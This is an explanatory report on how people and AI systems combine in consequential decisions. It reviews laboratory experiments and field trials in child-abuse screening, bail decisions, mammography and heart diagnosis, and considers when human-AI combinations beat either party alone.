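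Sepsis appears within hours or days, so Dutta and colleagues could check their model every week. They found no drift in almost six months. However, their weekly checks used the AUC and a related measure of ranking, and neither measures whether the probabilities are right. Small hospitals would also struggle to repeat these checks. The two smallest in the study had 102 sepsis cases between them in that time, so even together they would need about 11 months to reach the suggested 200.

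Once outcomes are known, software can recalibrate the scores automatically. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that a lung-disease model ranked patients about equally well across regions and periods, but its calibration varied. Recalibrating generally did no harm, even where the model may not have needed it. This supports routine updates when the cause of the change is understood. But if treatment caused the change, an automatic update could repeat the mistake of the hospital that stopped treating its 1,000 patients.

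A current AI agent could probably run all of these checks, look for a likely cause such as a new laboratory test, and draft a correction for staff to review. It would still need someone to find out what happened to the people the system scored. In Amsterdam, investigators learned which flags were wrong by investigating the flagged applications. To learn how many errors the model had missed, they would also have had to investigate a random sample of people it had not flagged, asking some for bank statements without any reason to suspect them.

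## Experiments on people and AI making the same judgements

Amsterdam apparently could not compare how its model and its caseworkers handled the same applications. Researchers can make that kind of comparison in laboratory experiments. They give the same cases to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to people who can see the system's answer, then score all three against answers they already have.

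### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result was expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If the standard deviation were 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points above people alone and about 2 points below the better of the two working alone.

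This is augmentation without complementarity, but the results varied enormously from one experiment to the next.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | 0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

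The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for the difference between cases where people were better than the AI and cases where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

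Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. If the same is true of resource decisions, combining professionals with AI looks less promising, because formulas have usually matched or beaten professionals at predicting outcomes.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the results are mostly evidence about giving people AI advice. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but three is too few for a firm conclusion. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

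### Practice and feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Their reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, covers the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

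| Results | Without feedback (g) | With feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The evidence is clearest for the −0.31 estimate, which is based on 148 results. The 0.30 estimate is based on 24, and its margin of error includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern still makes sense, because an explanation helps people decide whether to trust an answer only if they have learned which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

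Many resource decisions provide little of this feedback because their outcomes become known late or, as with jailed defendants, never. An agency could let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, although selective labels would affect those records too.

Experience changes how people use AI at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

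### The radiologist experiment

The earlier finding that radiologists double-count evidence they share with an AI comes from an unusually large experiment with professionals. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both.

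Most of the radiologists read each patient's case once. To see how the same person's judgement changed, the researchers had 33 others read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors order further tests only for some patients.

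The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that uses only the image. With an AUC of 0.85, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's lacked. Some of that information came from the clinical history, which brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers.

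On average, the radiologists did no better when they saw the AI's predictions, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped them when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but made them do worse when it was unsure.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a formula for how a radiologist's estimate changes:

log-odds of final estimate = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of unaided estimate.

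The AI's evidence is positive if its prediction makes the condition more likely and negative if less likely. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Treating the evidence as independent can push an estimate in the wrong direction, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only reduce its benefit.

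Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 60%. The AI usually gives about 60% to X-rays with such a shadow, but it gives this one 30%. That is lower than expected, so the radiologist ought to become less sure. Instead, they compare the 30% with the usual 20% and take it as mild support. The AI's evidence is then ln[(0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8)], or about 0.54, and the formula gives

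0.26 × 0.54 + 0.88 × 0.41 ≈ 0.50,

which is a probability of 62%. The estimate has gone up when it should have gone down.

The researchers estimated that the AI's evidence seemed to point the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, and in those, estimates got worse. In 25.1% it pointed the right way without seeming stronger than it was, and estimates improved a good deal. In the remaining 52.4% it seemed stronger than it was, and estimates got slightly worse. The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

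### Giving each scan to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign a scan either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. The AI alone does better than a radiologist who sees its prediction when that prediction is confident, but radiologists do better without seeing the prediction when it is uncertain.

The best division of scans between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the researchers assumed that each reading by a radiologist costs $10. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should read almost every scan. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read only about half, mostly without the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every scan, the most accurate division would lead to fewer costly errors and save $4.90 a patient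 in radiologists' time.

The researchers calculated these policies from the experiment's data and did not try them in a hospital. Radiologists who know they get only the difficult scans might read them differently. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would keep making the same mistakes. If training could teach them to allow for the evidence they share with the AI, many more scans should go to radiologists who have the AI's help.

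The average result also depends on what researchers count. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same radiologists' answers as yes-or-no decisions about 15 findings, whereas the main analysis focused on two broad ones. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error in every 200 decisions.

Martin also found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, as did those whose average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but feels 98% sure sees less reason to take the AI's advice. The link with confidence suggests that calibration matters in people as well as in models, but it was weaker and not statistically significant under a finer measure of calibration, so it is too early for hospitals to use it to choose who gets the software.

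### When the AI's confidence is no guide

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that this condition does not always hold. They used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online also took part.

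On the 952 questions used for the final comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending people the questions on which the model was less confident raised accuracy to 69.3%. That is about four more right answers, which could easily be luck.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. A rule that identified all of these and used people's answers for them would have reached about 78% accuracy. But the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in identifying those questions.

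The researchers also tried helping people with the questions the model was least confident about by showing them its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting the model's answer when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions. On questions the model got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

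In another version, the model broke each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents, but nobody got any of the deception questions right. The model had apparently divided up what a conversation was about and left out whether someone in it was being deceptive, so people couldn't correct the omission from the parts they were shown.

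The participants weren't specialists, and several of the tests need expert knowledge, so the results are a poor guide to what a doctor could add. The model's unreliable confidence scores matter more for an agency. Before using such scores to divide its cases, it would need to check on its own records that they are lower when the system is wrong.

### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

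If people handle AI advice badly, one solution is to have them judge cases without it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Beyond AI advice*, a second paper led by Julian Berger. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer and breaks the tie. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

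The researchers applied the method to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopy images, rearrest, fake videos and other subjects. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

This result comes from the roughly one-third of cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The table applies the study's average rates to 100 cases.

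| Method | Right answers in 21 cases where only the AI was right | Right answers in 13 cases where only the person was right | Total out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's answer and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly stuck to their own. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but when it correctly disagreed with them, they accepted its answer only about a third of the time. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

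The method suits resource decisions in one respect, because at least one person has independently reached every final decision and could be asked to explain it. It also takes more human work, since a second person had to judge between about a fifth and a half of cases, depending on the task. An organisation can keep its best people for that second role, and the less accurate first judges gained most from a strong tiebreaker. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares the same method with a majority vote of people alone and finds it up to 10 points more accurate, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

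Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing answers that people had already given. In a real office, the second person would know that a case was disputed and might take more care, or might guess the AI's answer. The method also fails when people are poor at the task, because two people who are close to guessing will often outvote a good AI. In a study of fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, some forms of advice with explanations did better than this method.

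### Sharing out appointments

Most of these experiments treat each case separately, but giving one person a flat or an appointment leaves fewer for everyone else. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for such allocation problems with 800 people recruited online. In each round, 20 invented patients needed places in ten appointment slots, each with room for two. The aim was for as many patients as possible to turn up. The algorithm first made its highest-confidence matches, then left the remaining patients to a participant, who had two minutes to place them.

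The researchers varied how many of the 20 patients the algorithm left for participants to place. Results were best when it left 18, and were better than those of either the algorithm or people working alone. Participants seemed to have too much to do when they had 19 or 20 patients to place.

This result is weak evidence about whether people can add to a good algorithm, because the researchers deliberately gave theirs worse information than the participants had. They wanted to imitate a clinic where staff know more than is in the records. The top 40% of participants also did best with no help. Some of the benefit may come from the time limit, since the researchers randomly filled any places that participants had not assigned. A housing official with a whole day might place 20 people well alone, but would struggle to compare 1,000 applicants for 100 flats.

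The method for choosing how many cases to leave to the person is more widely useful. The program tries different numbers, records the results and gradually settles on the best one. Because "all" and "none" are among the options, the best setting can't be worse on average than either the person or the algorithm alone. An agency could use the method without knowing how good its staff are, provided it finds out how the decisions turned out.

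### Recommendations built around people's mistakes

Another approach keeps the advice but changes what the system learns. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) points out that developers usually build an algorithm as if it would make the decision itself. If people follow it only when they are unsure, its accuracy on the other cases doesn't improve their decisions.

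Suppose a manager assesses 100 job applicants. The manager is confident about 70 of them and unsure about 30, and follows an algorithm only when unsure.

| Who decides | Right out of 70 confident cases | Right out of 30 unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Algorithm A alone | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| Algorithm B alone | 49 | 23 | 72 |
| Manager with A | 63 | 17 | 80 |
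| Manager with B | 63 | 23 | 86 |

Algorithm B performs worst of the three on its own but helps the manager the most. A company choosing by overall accuracy would buy A.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. They randomly varied which algorithm gave the recommendations. The best one assumed that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone, a rare case of complementarity with ordinary advice. An earlier review that they cite found 53 articles that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and people with AI did best in only 16.

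The approach depends on knowing how people will respond. If the manager followed Algorithm B on every applicant, the total would fall from 86 to 72. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving some recommendations at random to find out when people follow them. To learn from people's mistakes, developers also need records of which unaided decisions were wrong, and the selective labels problem makes those hard to get in hiring.

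### What stronger models would change

The AI systems in these experiments are well behind today's best. The meta-analysis stops in June 2023, the radiologists' AI dates from 2019, and Xu and colleagues used a small model. As models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and on tasks where it already did, combining the two gave worse results than the AI alone, whereas the combination helped where people were better. A current model that reads both the clinical notes and the X-ray would probably also leave the radiologists less to add.

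For the tiebreaker method, it's possible to work out how good people would have to be. Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent. The method changes the AI's answer only when two people both disagree with it, so it beats the AI alone if those two people are more likely to be right than the AI is:

(p / (1 − p))² > q / (1 − q).

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy each person needs |
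|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

People can thus be much less accurate than the AI and still improve on it. Against the hotel-review AI, which was right 87% of the time, they would have needed to be right about 72% of the time, but they were right only 51% of the time. If people tend to make the same mistakes as each other or as the AI, they need to be more accurate than the table shows.

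A more accurate AI would not by itself stop people double-counting shared evidence. It might be less confident when it is wrong, which would help an agency divide the work, but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that.

Choosing between a person's answer and the AI's can raise accuracy above the AI's own by at most the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. That share was 8.9% of Xu and colleagues' questions and about 13% of cases in the tiebreaker data. An agency can estimate it before buying a system by having staff judge a few hundred old cases with known outcomes and running the system on the same files. If staff are right and the system is wrong in only 1% of those cases, choosing perfectly between them would add at most one right answer per hundred cases.

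## Field trials in child protection, bail and cancer screening

In most of those experiments, the answers did not affect anyone's treatment or freedom. A few research teams have tested AI systems on decisions that took effect. They usually chose at random where staff could use the system, then tracked what happened to the children, defendants or patients.

### A risk score for reports of child abuse

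American child-protection agencies handle about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. Staff often have only minutes to decide which families to visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial of a tool for this decision in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

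Three or four teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning. For each report, they heard the caller's account, looked up the family's history and agreed on whether to send an investigator. They sent one for about 30% of reports.

The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal into foster care within two years. Removal served as a proxy for serious maltreatment. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which had built a similar tool for Allegheny County, fitted the model to about 500,000 past cases. The model's AUC was 0.76. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency, which workers could already look up. The model did not use the new allegation.

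The researchers randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores the team could see or a group whose scores it could not. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could compare families whose scores were always available with families whose scores never were. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

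The researchers measured the results with statewide hospital records, which the model's developers had not used and the teams could not see. They counted visits starting 30 days after a child entered the trial. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | Probability by chance |
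|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 11% |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 34% |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 6% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 14% |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 59% |

All six measures improved, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. When the researchers combined the six measures into an index of harm, it fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). They had chosen the measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

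This is fairly good evidence that the tool protected some children, but the 21% figure is much less certain than it looks. The rate of investigation stayed the same, so the agency did not achieve the improvement by investigating more families.

### Using a score without following it

The teams investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, whether or not they could see the scores, even though children with high scores went on to suffer more harm. State law may partly explain this, because it requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency. A child with a long history may have a score of 20, yet the latest report may describe nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The agency had also already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year, so another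 visit might have added little.

With the tool, the teams seem to have chosen different children to investigate at a given score. For example, if 100 children had a score of 20, the teams might investigate 30 of them with or without the tool, but the 30 they chose with it would be in more danger.

The harm suffered by children the teams did not investigate supports this explanation. Random assignment made the two groups of families similar at the start, so if uninvestigated children did better in one group, the teams in that group had probably left out safer children. The harm index for uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among those with a score of 20, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm without the tool and 0.1 above it with the tool. Investigators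 also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, and on 6% when it had not.

It is less clear how the score helped. Grimon and Mills think it saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider what was new in the report. When the score was available, the teams' notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words such as "new" and "prior". The benefit was concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the trial cannot rule out that seeing any score simply reminded workers to think about family history. A county could test this by giving some teams a written summary of the history without a number.

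The effect on racial disparities is also uncertain. Without the tool, the rate at which teams investigated children with below-average scores was 60 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children with similar scores. This gap nearly disappeared when teams could see the scores, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of gaps in harm between disadvantaged and other children, but that result came from a software error. In the current version, the estimated gaps are still 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but chance could explain the change.

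### Estimating a rule that nobody tried

The law did not allow the agency to let the score decide, so the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided that way. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Using the families whose scores the teams could not see, they compared the teams' choices with those the agency would have made under this rule.

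Suppose the teams and the rule would each select 30 of 100 such children for investigation, with 10 selected by both and 50 by neither. The table shows how the method fills in the outcomes under the rule.

| | Teams investigated | Teams did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would investigate | 10 children: use the real outcome | 20 children: subtract an assumed benefit from the real harm |
| Rule would not investigate | 20 children: assume they would have done no worse without a visit | 50 children: use the real outcome |

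The assumption about the 20 children whom only the teams investigated favours the rule, because some of them probably benefited from the visit. Nobody knows how much the other 20 would have benefited from a visit, so the researchers tried a range of values. They never set a child's estimated harm below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

Even on these generous terms, average harm under the rule was slightly higher than the actual harm among families whose teams saw the score, for any benefit the researchers considered realistic. But the difference was well within the margin of error. According to the paper's abstract, workers with the tool would outperform automation, but this result supports only the weaker claim that the rule probably would not have done better. Following the rule would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income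 families than the teams did without the tool, with no sign that those children would have been safer.

The researchers also asked whether the agency should require an investigation for every child with a very high score. Without the tool, this requirement might have helped, because teams missed some children with a score of 20 who later came to serious harm. Once teams could see the score, they seemed to find most of those children themselves, so the requirement would mainly have added visits.

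The trial compared teams with a system that had no information about the new allegation. It would usually pass over a child with no history, even if a teacher had just reported a serious injury. A current language model could read the caller's account along with the old records, and the trial provides little evidence of how well teams would do against such a model.

### More action on the children at highest risk

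*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with different results, that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. When supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

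The contrast is probably due partly to the different decisions the scores informed. The Colorado teams used theirs only to decide whether to open an investigation, and investigators did not routinely see it. The Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and at that stage a family's history may be a better guide to how much help it needs. An undated LehighValleyNews.com article, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, describes an earlier and more automatic use of the county's tool. If a screener rejected a report and the child's score was 8 or lower out of 20, the supervisor could drop the case without reading the file.

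The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting, so the extra placements alone could explain some of the drop. In Colorado, repeat reports fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance, even though children seemed safer based on hospital visits. Reports depend partly on who sees the child, so hospital records would be a useful check on the Northampton result.

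A risk score could also affect the outcome it predicts. According to the same article, Northampton's tool predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home within a year, and the chance of placement is about 1% in the lowest band and 38% in the highest. Suppose supervisors who see a high score place more of those children, and the rate in the top band rises to 45%. An analyst might conclude that the tool had underestimated risk and raise the scores, which could lead to still more placements.

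In a third county, workers responded to a similar score mainly by investigating fewer low-risk reports. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, using a technical fault that caused a large county in the western United States to display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score also moved some investigated families onto a less intrusive track, but it had no clear effect on high-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had no obvious reason to play down its value.

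The fading matters for the other two trials, which lasted 17 and 14 months. In Colorado, the benefit was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and absent in the last. Grimon and Mills attribute this to those who entered the trial late having little time left to have hospital visits. That is plausible, but a loss of interest in the tool would produce the same pattern.

### Randomising advice to a judge

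The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a points formula called the Public Safety Assessment. The formula uses a defendant's age and a few facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, which requires no deposit. The judge made every bail decision but saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

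Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released. Court records show the first kind of error but not the second, because of the selective labels problem.

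Randomising the advice gets round this problem. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants without the recommendation and another 1,000 with it.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 580 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 140 |
| Cash bail, behaviour if released unknown | 300 | 280 |

Cases were assigned at random to be decided with or without the recommendation, so both groups should have about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. That number is unknown, but per 1,000 cases, the judge released 560 such people without bail in the group without the recommendation and 580 in the group with it. The recommendation therefore prevented 20 needless demands for bail per 1,000 cases, and the number of mistaken releases stayed the same.

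In general, the change in total loss is

change in (released and arrested) − ℓ × change in (released and not arrested),

where ℓ is how bad a needless demand for bail is compared with a release that leads to a new arrest. In the example, with ℓ = 1, the change is 0 − 0.02, or two fewer errors per 100 cases. Every quantity except ℓ comes from court records. The method assumes that defendants don't behave differently because the judge saw a recommendation, and that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's next decision. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more believable.

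The real advice did not significantly change how often the judge made either kind of error, and the judge's overall error rate was about the same with or without it.

### Why the advice did not help

The trial's results suggest a reason but can't establish it. The judge disagreed with the formula in a little over 30% of cases, and seeing its recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points, so the advice changed few decisions. When they disagreed, the formula usually recommended cash bail and the judge favored release, so agreeing with it more often would have meant demanding more bail, much of it needless. The formula also relied on a few facts that a judge could probably find in the criminal record, so the judge may have learned little from it.

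The researchers then estimated how the formula would have done alone. This was harder, because the formula would have released some people from whom the judge demanded bail, and no one knows how those people would have behaved if released without bail. But the researchers could work out the best and worst possible results.

Of the 1,000 defendants in the first column of the table, the judge released 700 and demanded cash bail from 300. Suppose the formula would have demanded bail from 200 of the 700, and court records show that 150 of those 200 stayed out of trouble. It would also have released 110 of the 300. If all 110 would have stayed out of trouble, the formula avoids 110 needless demands but makes 150 others, a net increase of 40. If none would have, the increase is 150. The formula is therefore certain to demand more needless bail than the judge, even though nobody knows what the 110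 would have done.

It avoids the judge's 50 mistaken releases, but its total number of errors could be anywhere from 10 fewer than the judge's to 210 more. The judge is sure to be better only if needless bail is more than 1.25 times as bad as a mistaken release.

The real results followed the same pattern. The formula alone would have produced substantially more needless bail. The judge clearly caused less total harm than the formula only if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. When the two errors were weighted equally, the overall comparison was inconclusive, although the judge was significantly more accurate for non-white defendants. The formula was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

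Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the exercise with Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the same facts as the formula and asked whether to impose cash bail. Its recommendations would also have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions, both overall and in every group of defendants the researchers examined. This is poor evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and the researchers did not give Llama 3 the full case file.

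How harsh both systems are depends partly on where people set the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues' New York simulation compared a model with judges while holding the number of people in jail constant, and found large gains from the model. The Wisconsin comparison tested the recommendation as officials had designed it. A more lenient version might have done better. Researchers could use the same trial data to check, because the method works for any rule they can apply to past cases.

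The researchers also looked for cases where showing the recommendation would help. The best rule showed it only for defendants with high scores for all three risks, and would have prevented about one error per 100 cases. Their interim data covered about 40% of the trial's cases, so they present the results as an illustration of the method rather than final findings. According to Grimon and Mills, the data also come from a single judge, so another judge might have gained more or less from the advice.

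### Replacing the second reader of a mammogram

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each one, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested software that decided which mammograms needed both readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 of the 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

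For half of the women, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. For the other half, the software first gave the mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the mammogram if the risk was low or intermediate, and two read it if the risk was high. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That works out to roughly 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the measured reduction in the trial was 44%.

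The trial mainly tested whether the software led radiologists to miss more cancers. It compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the other group (93 cases). The trial aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group met that target, though the upper end was only just below the limit of 1.20. Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

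*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of medical AI, reports that screening also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

That rise needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening, divided by those plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is

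6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

The figure goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have made the woman ill. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers may be dangerous ones found a screening round earlier, which would be a benefit. If so, later rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers, so the effect of AI screening on either is unknown.

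In the MASAI trial, software replaced most of the second readings and determined which mammograms got more of the radiologists' time. A radiologist still read every mammogram, usually with the software's marks visible. Because the trial combined replacement with advice, it can't show how much of the improvement came from each. A hospital that used the software only to assign readers, and hid the marks, might get better or worse results.

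Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the software on its own. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results counted as no worse than two radiologists. However, mammograms the software flagged went to a meeting of radiologists, so people still helped decide which women to call back. The results also cover only cancers found at screening, whereas MASAI followed women for two years to learn what screening had missed.

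### A stethoscope that doctors rarely used

A tool that works well on each patient can still fail to improve care. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which British researchers gave 96 general practices a stethoscope that uses AI to look for three heart conditions, and compared them with 109 practices that did not have it. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity.

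After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. The 972 clinicians who used it recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 registered patients. Using the device was associated with detecting more cases of all three conditions, but clinicians may have chosen patients they already suspected of having heart trouble, so this does not prove the device caused the difference. Even if the device helps, patients do not benefit when staff leave it unused. Comparing whole practices took this into account, which a study of only the examined patients would not have done.

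### Why the results differ

The trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate why some tools helped and others did not, but more sophisticated technology does not seem to be the reason. The Colorado score was a weighted sum of facts from old records, yet it appears to have protected children, while the AI stethoscope had no measurable effect on diagnosis.

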